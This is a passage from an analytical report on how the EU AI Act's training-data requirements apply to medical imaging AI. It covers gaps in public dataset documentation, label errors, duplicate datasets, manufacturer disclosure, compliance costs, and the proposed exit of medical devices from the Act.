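A flaw in a public dataset becomes a legal problem only for a provider that uses the data without dealing with the flaw.

### What datasets record about their patients

Annex IV requires a provider to describe the main characteristics of its training data, and the provider can hardly judge whether the data are representative without knowing who the patients were. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reviewed the data behind competitions in which research teams try to solve the same imaging task. Organisers reported the sex distribution for 30% of tasks and a sufficiently detailed age distribution for only 5%. For 26%, they gave partial age information, such as a mean. They gave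 no information on the type of scanner or other device for 43%.

Only 19% of tasks came with a sufficient description of how the organisers had divided the data, for example into training and test sets. A company that reuses such a division cannot be sure that the test is independent, since the same patient may appear in both sets. It could divide the data again if it knew which images belonged to which patient. But *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) checked ten of the most cited medical imaging datasets and found that only six clearly reported this.

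The organisers may know more than they published, so a company should ask them before giving up on a dataset. As suppliers of public data, though, they may have no duty to answer.

Missing skin-tone records are a particular problem in skin image datasets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, describes algorithms that performed significantly worse on darker skin after training mostly on light skin. It also cites a count in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, also from 2024, found a similar lack of reporting across 54 datasets.

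*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), an overview of earlier reviews, identified 35 public datasets, of which three explicitly included skin tone. This newest count does not look much better than the earlier ones, but the reviews selected datasets differently, so their figures do not establish a trend.

More than 70% of contributors to the 35 datasets came from North America, Europe or Oceania. Article 10 refers to the setting in which the system will be used, which makes this imbalance less serious, since images from Europe may suit European hospitals. But many of those hospitals' patients have dark skin, and a company cannot check how well its product works for them without skin-tone labels.

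The best figures for eye images concern data used to test real products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 approved products for analysing eye images, 35 of them approved in the EU. The published studies of these products described 192 datasets or patient groups and reported age for 52% of them, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. These details are close to what Annex IV requires on testing, but the figures come from journal articles, and manufacturers may have recorded more in their own files.

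*A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Moorfields Cornea Anterior Segment Dataset (CADMUS)* shows that good documentation is possible. It describes 945,243 eye images from 22,482 patients and reports the patients' age, sex and ethnicity. For instance, 40.0% are White, 19.6% Asian and 13.4% Black. A company should still check the arithmetic, because the datasheet reports that 5,676 patients, or 96.1%, had more than one visit, but 5,676 is only about a quarter of 22,482.

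### Whether the patients suit the product

When datasets do record age, the records can show that the data are unsuitable for a product. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 180 public datasets. In the 117 with enough information, 0.9% of patients (4,558 of 489,743) were children. By comparison, children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems.

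The review estimated that there were 47 adult X-rays for every X-ray of a child. Even fewer children's X-rays would be usable for a chest product, because 70% of them came from one dataset for estimating bone age.

Erdman and colleagues also trained networks on four mainly adult chest X-ray datasets to detect an enlarged heart, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children aged up to ten from a hospital in Vietnam. The networks wrongly detected an enlarged heart more often in younger children, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and the rate of false alarms. Adjusting the images' contrast did not solve the problem.

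The team deliberately chose a difficult case, since children naturally have larger hearts relative to their chests. The experiment also cannot show how much disease the networks would miss, because all the children were healthy. Still, a company that trained a product on such data and sold it for patients of all ages would struggle to comply with Article 10.

Public chest X-ray datasets also differ in the adults they include. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2026) gives these figures for five of them:

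| Dataset | Country | Women | Average age | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Spain | 49.6% | 58.6 | 31.4% |
| CheXpert | US | 40.7% | 60.6 | 10.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | US | 47.5% | 61.6 | 38.3% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | US | 44.0% | 46.6 | 58.4% |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | Not given | Not given | 70.7% |

Only PadChest comes from the EU. The share of healthy images ranges from 10% to 71%, so a company that tested its classifier on CheXpert without adjusting for this would misjudge how often its marks are correct in an ordinary hospital.

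Such figures also depend on how hospitals select patients and what they record about them. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that the NIH images come from a research hospital that selects patients according to the illnesses it is studying. In MIMIC-CXR, about 100,000 X-rays have no record of race or ethnicity because the hospital collected this information only for patients admitted to intensive care. A company that used the remaining records to look for ethnic bias would learn little about emergency patients who never needed intensive care.

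Article 10 does not require equal shares from each patient group, so a group's small percentage alone cannot show that a dataset is unsuitable. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* used a CheXpert sample of 127,118 scans, of which 78% came from White patients and 7% from Black patients. That 7% is roughly 8,900 scans, which may be enough for a useful comparison, depending on how many patients they represent and how many of those patients had the disease.

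### How often chest X-ray labels are wrong

Article 10 also requires data to be free of errors to the best extent possible for the intended purpose. Software generated the labels in the NIH and CheXpert datasets from radiologists' reports. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a 2020 study, three non-radiologist physicians each checked 100 images from both datasets, and a radiologist checked 200 from each dataset twice.

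| Reader | NIH labels judged correct | CheXpert labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| First physician | 75% | 65% |
| Second physician | 65% | 77% |
| Third physician | 84% | 61% |
| Radiologist, first reading | 67.5% | 81% |
| Radiologist, second reading | 65% | 77% |

Judging by these figures, between a sixth and two-fifths of the labels were wrong, but this estimate is rough. With 100 images, each physician's result has a margin of error of seven to ten percentage points, and the physicians disagreed widely. A physician who sees only the image may also reject a correct label that the original radiologist based on the patient's history or an earlier scan.

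The radiologist was not fully consistent either. The two readings agreed for 92% of the NIH images but reportedly for only 56% of the CheXpert images. The 56% figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because if one reading matched the labels for 81% of images and the other for 77%, they should have agreed for at least 58%.

Even the best result in the table leaves 16% of labels in doubt. In the earlier calculation, an error rate of only 5% lowered the example classifier's measured sensitivity by 29 points. A company should therefore check such labels before using them to test a product.

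Large-scale relabelling is feasible. Radiologists reassessed 30,000 of the roughly 112,000 NIH images for a pneumonia-detection competition, according to *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. The new labels give a company a better starting point, but only for pneumonia-like changes in the lung, so a product that looks for other diseases would need more work.

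### What gets lost when people copy datasets

Article 10 requires a provider to know where its data came from, and Annex IV requires the provider to describe that provenance. This becomes difficult when people copy a dataset without its documentation.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues traced the reuse of ISIC, a public archive of skin images. The original datasets take up 38 gigabytes. In May 2024, the data platform Kaggle held 640 ISIC-related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Some made useful additions, such as outlines of the skin lesions. But several popular versions, with about 13,000 downloads, did not name the source or the licence.

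Other copies were wrong or probably should not have existed. A Kaggle dataset with "lung" in its title contained images of hearts. Hugging Face hosted an undocumented copy of MIMIC-CXR, although users of the original must agree not to share it. Kaggle rates its datasets for usability, but even a perfect score did not guarantee good documentation. An entry on provenance could be as vague as "uses internet sources".

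The original documentation often still exists, so a company can avoid many of these problems by getting it from the first publisher. Erdman and colleagues found the same loss of information in more formal releases. Of the 180 datasets in their review, 16 reused data from other public datasets, and eight of those 16 omitted patients' ages that the originals had recorded.

Duplicated data can also invalidate a test. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and searched them for duplicates. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median, which gave each scan a code of 4,096 ones and zeros. Scans with nearly identical codes were probably duplicates. With some manual tracing and adjustments for particular datasets, the team found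 118,487 duplicate pairs.

Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by only 7.2%, but 136 of its 253 datasets overlapped with at least one other, counting the 782 datasets from one brain-imaging archive as one. For example, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include scans from a third dataset, AutoPET. A company that trained its system on FLARE23 and tested it on DAP-Atlas could therefore be testing on scans used in training. Because testing data must be independent, the company would have to find and remove the overlap.

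The true number of duplicates is probably higher. When the team checked 1,000 pairs that the codes had identified as duplicates, 989 were duplicates. But of 4,000 pairs that the codes had not identified, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan. A company therefore cannot rely on software alone to prove that its test set is independent, and also needs records of where each dataset came from. The study did not cover ordinary X-rays, so it gives no estimate for datasets like those used for the example classifier.

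### Assessments based on the Act itself

Few studies have measured medical AI or health data directly against the Act. *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework* (2025) describes one study by Sovrano and colleagues, who derived a checklist from Articles 9, 13 and 14 and Annex IV. They applied it to a model that predicts medical expenditure and found gaps in the model's technical documentation that could hinder a conformity assessment. The study covered only one system, and the checklist did not draw on Article 10.

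*The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* (2025) offers a method for rating biomedical datasets that takes Article 10 into account, because existing methods did not. It states that both providers and deployers must show that training, validation and testing data meet the standards, although Article 10 places that duty on providers alone. A score could help a provider choose between datasets, but like a datasheet or quality label, it cannot show that the data suit a particular product.

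*VIDS* scored four well-known public datasets (CheXpert, LIDC-IDRI, BraTS and MSD) against the documentation standard it proposes. They averaged 29% overall, 25% for documentation of quality and 8% for provenance. CheXpert, BraTS and MSD had no record of where individual annotations came from.

Annex IV does not expressly require a separate history for each annotation, so these low scores do not mean that the datasets fail it. As the designers point out, no standard required such records when the datasets appeared. But a provider has to describe the labelling procedure, and it would have to reconstruct any part of it that the publishers did not record.

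Better records would not solve a shortage of suitable patients in the data. The European Society of Radiology, in *Guiding AI in radiology*, welcomes Article 10 but argues that providers can comply only if high-quality data are available, so it wants the European Health Data Space to start promptly. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (2026) notes that collecting new data is slow and expensive, and that existing datasets may not have the characteristics a developer needs.

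### What manufacturers publish about their products

The weaknesses of public datasets may not carry over to commercial products. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues think companies are unlikely to rely on open data alone, because they can buy better images and labels or obtain them under agreements. Researchers, by contrast, often use public data. Erdman and colleagues examined 46 papers from a medical imaging conference and found that 37 used it.

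*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of products. It covers all 14 radiology products that a Dutch register listed in January 2023 as Class IIb under the medical device regulation. Four of these read chest X-rays, as the example classifier does. The team searched manufacturers' websites, scientific articles and the EU's medical device database, Eudamed, for answers to 55 questions. Each full answer earned a product one point, and each partial answer earned half a point.

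The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Seven products had no public information about their training data at all. Several of the questions correspond to information that Annex IV will require in the technical file:

| Information, at least partly public | Products out of 14 | Point of Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 5 | 2(d) |
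| When they were collected | 3 | 2(d) |
| Which devices produced the images | 2 | 2(d) |
| How people or software labelled them | 3 | 2(d) |
| Patients' demographic and clinical characteristics | 3 | 2(d) |
| Performance across demographic groups | 5 | 2(g) and 3 |

The makers of the other nine products may still have known where their training data came from. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have given authorities or customers unpublished information. The scores also depend heavily on whether a company publishes research. Products with scientific articles scored at least 22.7%, while those without scored at most 11.8%.

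The search also had practical limits. One person did the scoring and spent no more than ten minutes on each manufacturer's website. The team excluded paywalled articles and articles without a company author. It also did not check whether the information was correct, so a high score does not prove quality.

Some of the published details were useful. The maker of Transpara, which helps detect breast cancer, disclosed that Western populations were overrepresented in its training data and that this might explain weaker results in an Asian setting, a warning that hospitals can act on. Fehr and colleagues want the law to require companies to publish such information. Companies may object that details of their training data are trade secrets, but that argument is stronger for the images than for the patients' age range.

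### Whether published research supports the products

A group of Dutch researchers has tracked the scientific evidence for radiology AI products approved in the EU. Their first survey, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021), found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 products. Their latest, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), covers research published up to March 2023 and found at least one peer-reviewed article for 66% of 173 products.

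Time on the market explains part of the improvement. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%. But one article may not be very informative for a hospital. Only 31% of the 173 products had evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as effects on doctors' diagnoses, on treatment or on costs.

The newer articles also show that researchers seldom test products in varied settings, which matters because Article 10 requires data to reflect the place of use. Of the 421 articles added since the first survey, 41% used data from more than one centre, but only 10% from more than one country. About 34% used images from more than one manufacturer's machines, and 45% were independent of the company selling the product.

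The other products may still have evidence. Antonissen and colleagues note that manufacturers need clinical evidence for approval under device law, but that evidence is not public. The survey also ends in March 2023, so it misses later work, including two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening.

Eye products show a similar pattern. Ong and colleagues found no published evidence of performance for seven of the 36 products they examined, and fewer than two-fifths of the studies were independent of the manufacturer. Ten of the 35 products approved in the EU were in Class I, which would normally keep them out of the high-risk tier. This is surprising because the products detect eye disease, and Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis in at least Class IIa. If these products move up a class, their makers will have to meet the data duties as well.

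Public information about medical AI products was still limited in 2026. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, published that May, reports that Eudamed was still not filled and lacked details of what products do and how companies validated them. Even a product's exact purpose can be hard to establish. *How AI should be used in radiology* reports that manufacturers gave no answer for 46 of 203 radiology products when asked in 2022 to supply or confirm the intended use. Without knowing the intended use, an outsider could not judge whether the training data suited the product, even with a full description of the data.

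## Should AI medical devices answer to both the AI Act and device law?

From 2 August 2028, makers of high-risk AI medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law. This may change before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's high-risk duties. Manufacturers have asked for a single set of rules because they fear doing the same work twice. But the two laws overlap least on training data. If the EU exempted devices from the Act and added no new rules to device law, most of what Article 10 requires of medical AI would disappear.

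### One file, one quality system, one assessment

A manufacturer can do much of the work for both laws at once. Article 8(2) lets it build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what it already has under device law, and the MDCG strongly encourages this. The example classifier's manufacturer would write one technical file containing both the Annex IV information on its data and the clinical evidence for the device. It would add procedures for data governance, logging and human oversight to its existing quality management system. The notified body that assesses the classifier as a device would also check it against Articles 8 to 15.

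This joint assessment gives the notified body specific powers over data. Under the parts of the Act's Annex VII that the MDCG lists as applying to medical devices, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, and it can run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. If the training data fail the requirements, the company must retrain the classifier before applying again.

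But the notified body might not read every file before a product goes on sale. Under device law, it examines a sample that includes at least one device from each category in Class IIa and at least one from each narrower "generic device group" in Class IIb. The MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to the AI Act part of the assessment. If the company sold four Class IIa products in the same category, it might launch the classifier before anyone outside the company had looked at its data.

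The two laws fit together least well on updates. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", while device law has its own test for changes to a certified device. A company that retrains its classifier on a second hospital's images has to apply both tests and could get different answers. For systems that keep learning after release, it can avoid this if it describes the planned changes in advance and the notified body accepts them at the first assessment. According to the MDCG, such changes should not trigger a new assessment under either law.

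### What device law already requires of data

Device law mainly regulates the evidence that a finished product works. The clinical data must be robust, come from well-designed studies and represent the device's intended use. The AI Act also regulates how the provider built the system. The main differences, drawn from the MDCG's comparison, are these:

| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
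|---|---|---|
| Data | Sound clinical data for evaluating the device | Rules on the origin, preparation and bias of training, validation and testing data |
| Risk | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, and risks from biased data |
| Tracing | An identification number that follows the device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of what the system does |
| Use by people | Design that reduces mistakes by users | Measures that let a person understand, override and stop the system |
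| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and other attacks | Protection against poisoned data and manipulated models |
| After release | Monitoring and reporting of harmful incidents | Where relevant, monitoring of interactions with other AI systems |

A good clinical study can reveal many faults in training data even if no one examines the data. If the example classifier learned from thousands of wrong labels, it may perform badly in the study.

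The study is much less likely to catch a fault that affects few patients. It may include only two or three diseased patients from a small minority, and the classifier could miss them all with little effect on its overall sensitivity. If records showed that the training data contained almost nobody from this minority, the company would have reason to investigate further. Article 10 requires the company to look for such gaps.

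The MDCG considers that training data must represent the intended patients under device law, citing the device regulations' rules on technical documentation. But it acknowledges that device law does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI. A notified body can therefore ask about training data, but device law gives the manufacturer no list like the one in Article 10(2) of the AI Act.

### How the exit would work

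Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI systems covered by the laws in Section A, which include the two medical device regulations, must meet the Act's full requirements. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft and other transport. The Act still classifies AI under those laws as high-risk, but Article 2(2), in its 2024 wording, applies almost none of the Act's other provisions to it. Instead, the EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for each kind of transport.

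On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the device regulations from Section A to Section B, in COM(2025) 1023. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the aim as easing compliance for device makers. Earlier amendments in Parliament would have done the same, and Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* that they would leave medical AI labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful high-risk obligations.

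That description fits the first day after an exit, but perhaps not the years that follow, because the Commission's proposal would also give it powers to set AI requirements within device law. Some governments want to complement these powers, according to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). How much patients would lose depends on whether and how soon the Commission used its powers.

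The Commission accompanied its proposal with an analysis of cost savings but no impact assessment. According to the Council of the EU, this was because the key features of existing law would remain unchanged. That may be fair for device law, but it is a weak reason for not assessing the exit, which would remove an entire set of requirements from medical AI.

The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11, which sets the risk class of medical software. TMF (2026), a German association for medical research networks, reads the new wording as leaving no software in Class I. It also found combinations that fall into both IIa and IIb, or both IIb and III. TMF expects frequent disputes between manufacturers, notified bodies and ethics committees, and wants a rule closer to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's classification.

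If TMF is right, the new Rule 11 would require a notified body for more software, so more of it would count as high-risk under the AI Act. But the move to Section B would remove most of the duties that come with that status. If the legislators adopted only the new Rule 11, the Act's data duties would apply to more medical software than they do now.

### Where the decision stands

The Commission has taken both sides of this question. In November 2025, its draft of the 2026 amendment kept medical devices under the Act and proposed only to delay its requirements. A month later, the Commission's reform of device law proposed removing them from the Act.

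Parliament then tried to include the exit in the 2026 amendment, voting by a large majority on 26 March to move both device regulations to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements and prevailed, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from MedTech Europe, the European association of medical technology companies. After sustained pressure from Germany, the political agreement of 7 May exempted industrial AI, which the EU's machinery law covers, but not medical devices.

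The dispute has now moved to the reform of the medical device rules. In June, the Council of the EU had almost finished its first reading of the text but had not agreed a negotiating position. Several governments supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, even though the Council had just blocked a similar change. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* covered the ministers' discussion. The work then passed to the Irish presidency.

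Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned in response that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. This suggests the committee kept some form of the exit. In June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, but on 25 November Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that it would vote in December.

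Even after Parliament votes, the Council has to settle its own position and the two institutions have to agree on a text. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network welcomed putting AI requirements in device law, but thought it unclear when or whether this would happen. The company behind the example classifier should therefore plan for both laws if it intends to launch in August 2028.

### Is the burden really double?

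MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says adding the AI Act creates complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising the standard. Industry organisations repeated the demand for a single regulatory route in October, according to Redacción Médica's *La industria europea pide una vía regulatoria única para la IA sanitaria* (2026).

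Another complaint is that the system is incomplete. In March, BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from the German medical technology association, listed national authorities, notified bodies authorised under the AI Act, and harmonised standards as missing. ZVEI's *AI Act und MDR/IVDR* (2025), a letter from Germany's electrical and digital industry association, points out that notified bodies for medical devices also need designation under the AI Act. If the example classifier's notified body lacked that designation in the summer of 2028, the company could have a finished product and a complete file but nobody to assess them.

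This second complaint is convincing, but it concerns timing more than the number of laws. Legislators have already postponed the duties by a year for that reason. If designations or standards are late again, another delay would solve the problem without permanently removing the requirements.

The complaint about duplication is only partly right. A company can keep one technical file and one quality system, but it has to follow two sets of definitions, guidelines and standards, and assess twice whether an update changes its product significantly. This is a burden, particularly for a small firm. The Commission could reduce it when it decides, by August 2027, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

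#### The TÜV AI.Lab analysis

The central disagreement is whether device law gives equivalent protection. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 areas of Section A product law it searched. Those 11 include both medical device regulations, which do not mention AI, autonomous systems or systems that continue to develop.

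Machinery law was the only product law that already addressed AI, and it did so only in part. It covers machines whose behaviour develops by itself and some autonomous mobile machines, but not AI that stops learning before sale, a category TÜV AI.Lab considers particularly important in practice. The legislators exempted machinery, although its law leaves out many ordinary AI systems.

The finding on devices is correct but limited, because a law can cover a risk without naming the technology that causes it. Device law does not mention AI, yet it would stop a manufacturer from selling a classifier that failed its clinical study. TÜV AI.Lab accepts that both device regulations contain general requirements for software, risk management and performance. Because it compared legal texts, its analysis cannot show how often notified bodies already ask about training data.

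TÜV AI.Lab also warns of a gap of five to ten years if product sectors leave the Act, because new sector rules would apply from the early to mid-2030s at the earliest. That estimate looks too high for medical devices, because the Act's duties for them start only in August 2028. If new rules applied between 2031 and 2035, the gap would last roughly two to seven years. TÜV AI.Lab's analysis also examined Parliament's plan for the 2026 amendment, which did not oblige anyone to write sector rules. The device reform at least gives the Commission the power to write them, although it need not do so quickly.

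Both sides have money at stake. TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture of five TÜV companies, which sell certification and so can get more work from more requirements. MedTech Europe represents the companies that would pay for that work.

The positions of MedTech Europe and TÜV AI.Lab are closer than they seem. MedTech Europe asks for the high-risk AI requirements to be kept but implemented through device law. Adding the substance of Article 10 to device law would meet that request and address much of TÜV AI.Lab's objection. The Commission's proposal falls short because it would lift the Act's duties from medical devices before anyone has written the replacements.

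### What compliance might cost

The Commission obtained cost estimates before it published its 2021 proposal. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues made them in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), taking as their example an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop:

| Duty | Estimated cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |
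| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 12% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | 37% |
| Total | €29,277 | 100% |

The total is about 17% of the system's development cost for a company that did none of this work before. A company that already does some of it would pay less. The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain.

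In the best-known criticism, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, calculated in 2021 that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Members of the study team replied that the center had applied their figures too broadly. They said the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies without a quality management system, and many companies already had one.

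That reply is especially strong for medical devices, because device law already requires such a system. The company behind the example classifier would have to extend its existing system, which should cost far less than €193,000.

The estimate for training data, however, looks too low for medical images. In the specimen entry for the technical file, two radiologists reviewed 2,000 X-rays. If each spent one minute per image and cost €80 an hour, the review alone would take about 67 hours and cost €5,300, nearly twice the study's figure for all the work on training data. The company would still have to trace where the images came from, remove duplicates and check the results for bias.

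These figures are also a poor guide to how much an exit would save. Device law would still require clinical evidence, risk management and a technical file, so the savings would come mainly from work that only the AI Act requires, much of it on data. The estimates are also for the 2021 text, before legislators changed the data requirements and added the duty to correct bias.

### What would happen to the data duties?

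If the present law stays in place, the company will have to comply with Article 10 in full from August 2028, except where the Commission limits duties that device law already covers. If medical devices move to Section B and nobody adopts AI rules for them, the position would be very different:

| Subject | Both laws apply | Exit without replacement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, labelling and cleaning of training data | The company must manage and document them | No specific duty, though the notified body may ask |
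| Clinical test data | Device law and Article 10 both apply | Device law applies |
| Bias in the data | The company must look for it and correct it | The company must deal with it where it affects safety or performance |
| Help from the hospital that supplied images | Article 25(4) probably requires a written agreement | The company gets only what it negotiates |
| Failure of the training data requirements | The company must retrain before it applies again | No equivalent rule |

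An exit could even remove a permission that companies already have. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed them to use data on ethnic origin to check for bias. Article 2(2), in its 2024 wording, lists the few provisions that apply to Section B systems, and that permission is not among them. Unless the reform preserves it, a company that wanted to check its classifier for ethnic bias voluntarily might need another legal basis.

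A third possibility is that the Commission moves the devices to Section B and adopts AI requirements under device law at about the same time. The data duties could then carry over almost unchanged, but only if the new rules covered training data as well as clinical data and included something like Article 25(4), so that manufacturers could get the information they need from their suppliers.

Under any of these outcomes, the high-risk duties would still apply to healthcare AI systems that are high-risk only because of their use. For example, software that a public authority uses to decide who receives home care is not a medical device, so changes to device law would not affect it. Its provider would have to comply with Article 10 from December 2027.

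Emergency triage software is harder because it can be a medical device and also appear in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The MDCG thinks the product route alone should prevail when both apply. On that view, a move to Section B would free a commercial triage device from Article 10 despite the Annex III listing. Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft guidelines as applying both routes side by side, in which case the same device would keep its duties.

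On the MDCG's view, a company selling a triage tool to hundreds of hospitals would not have to govern its training data under Article 10 after an exit, but a hospital that built a similar tool for its own emergency department still would, because only the Annex III route applies to in-house devices. The legislators could avoid this odd result by stating in the reform that a medical device used for a purpose listed in Annex III remains subject to the Act's requirements.
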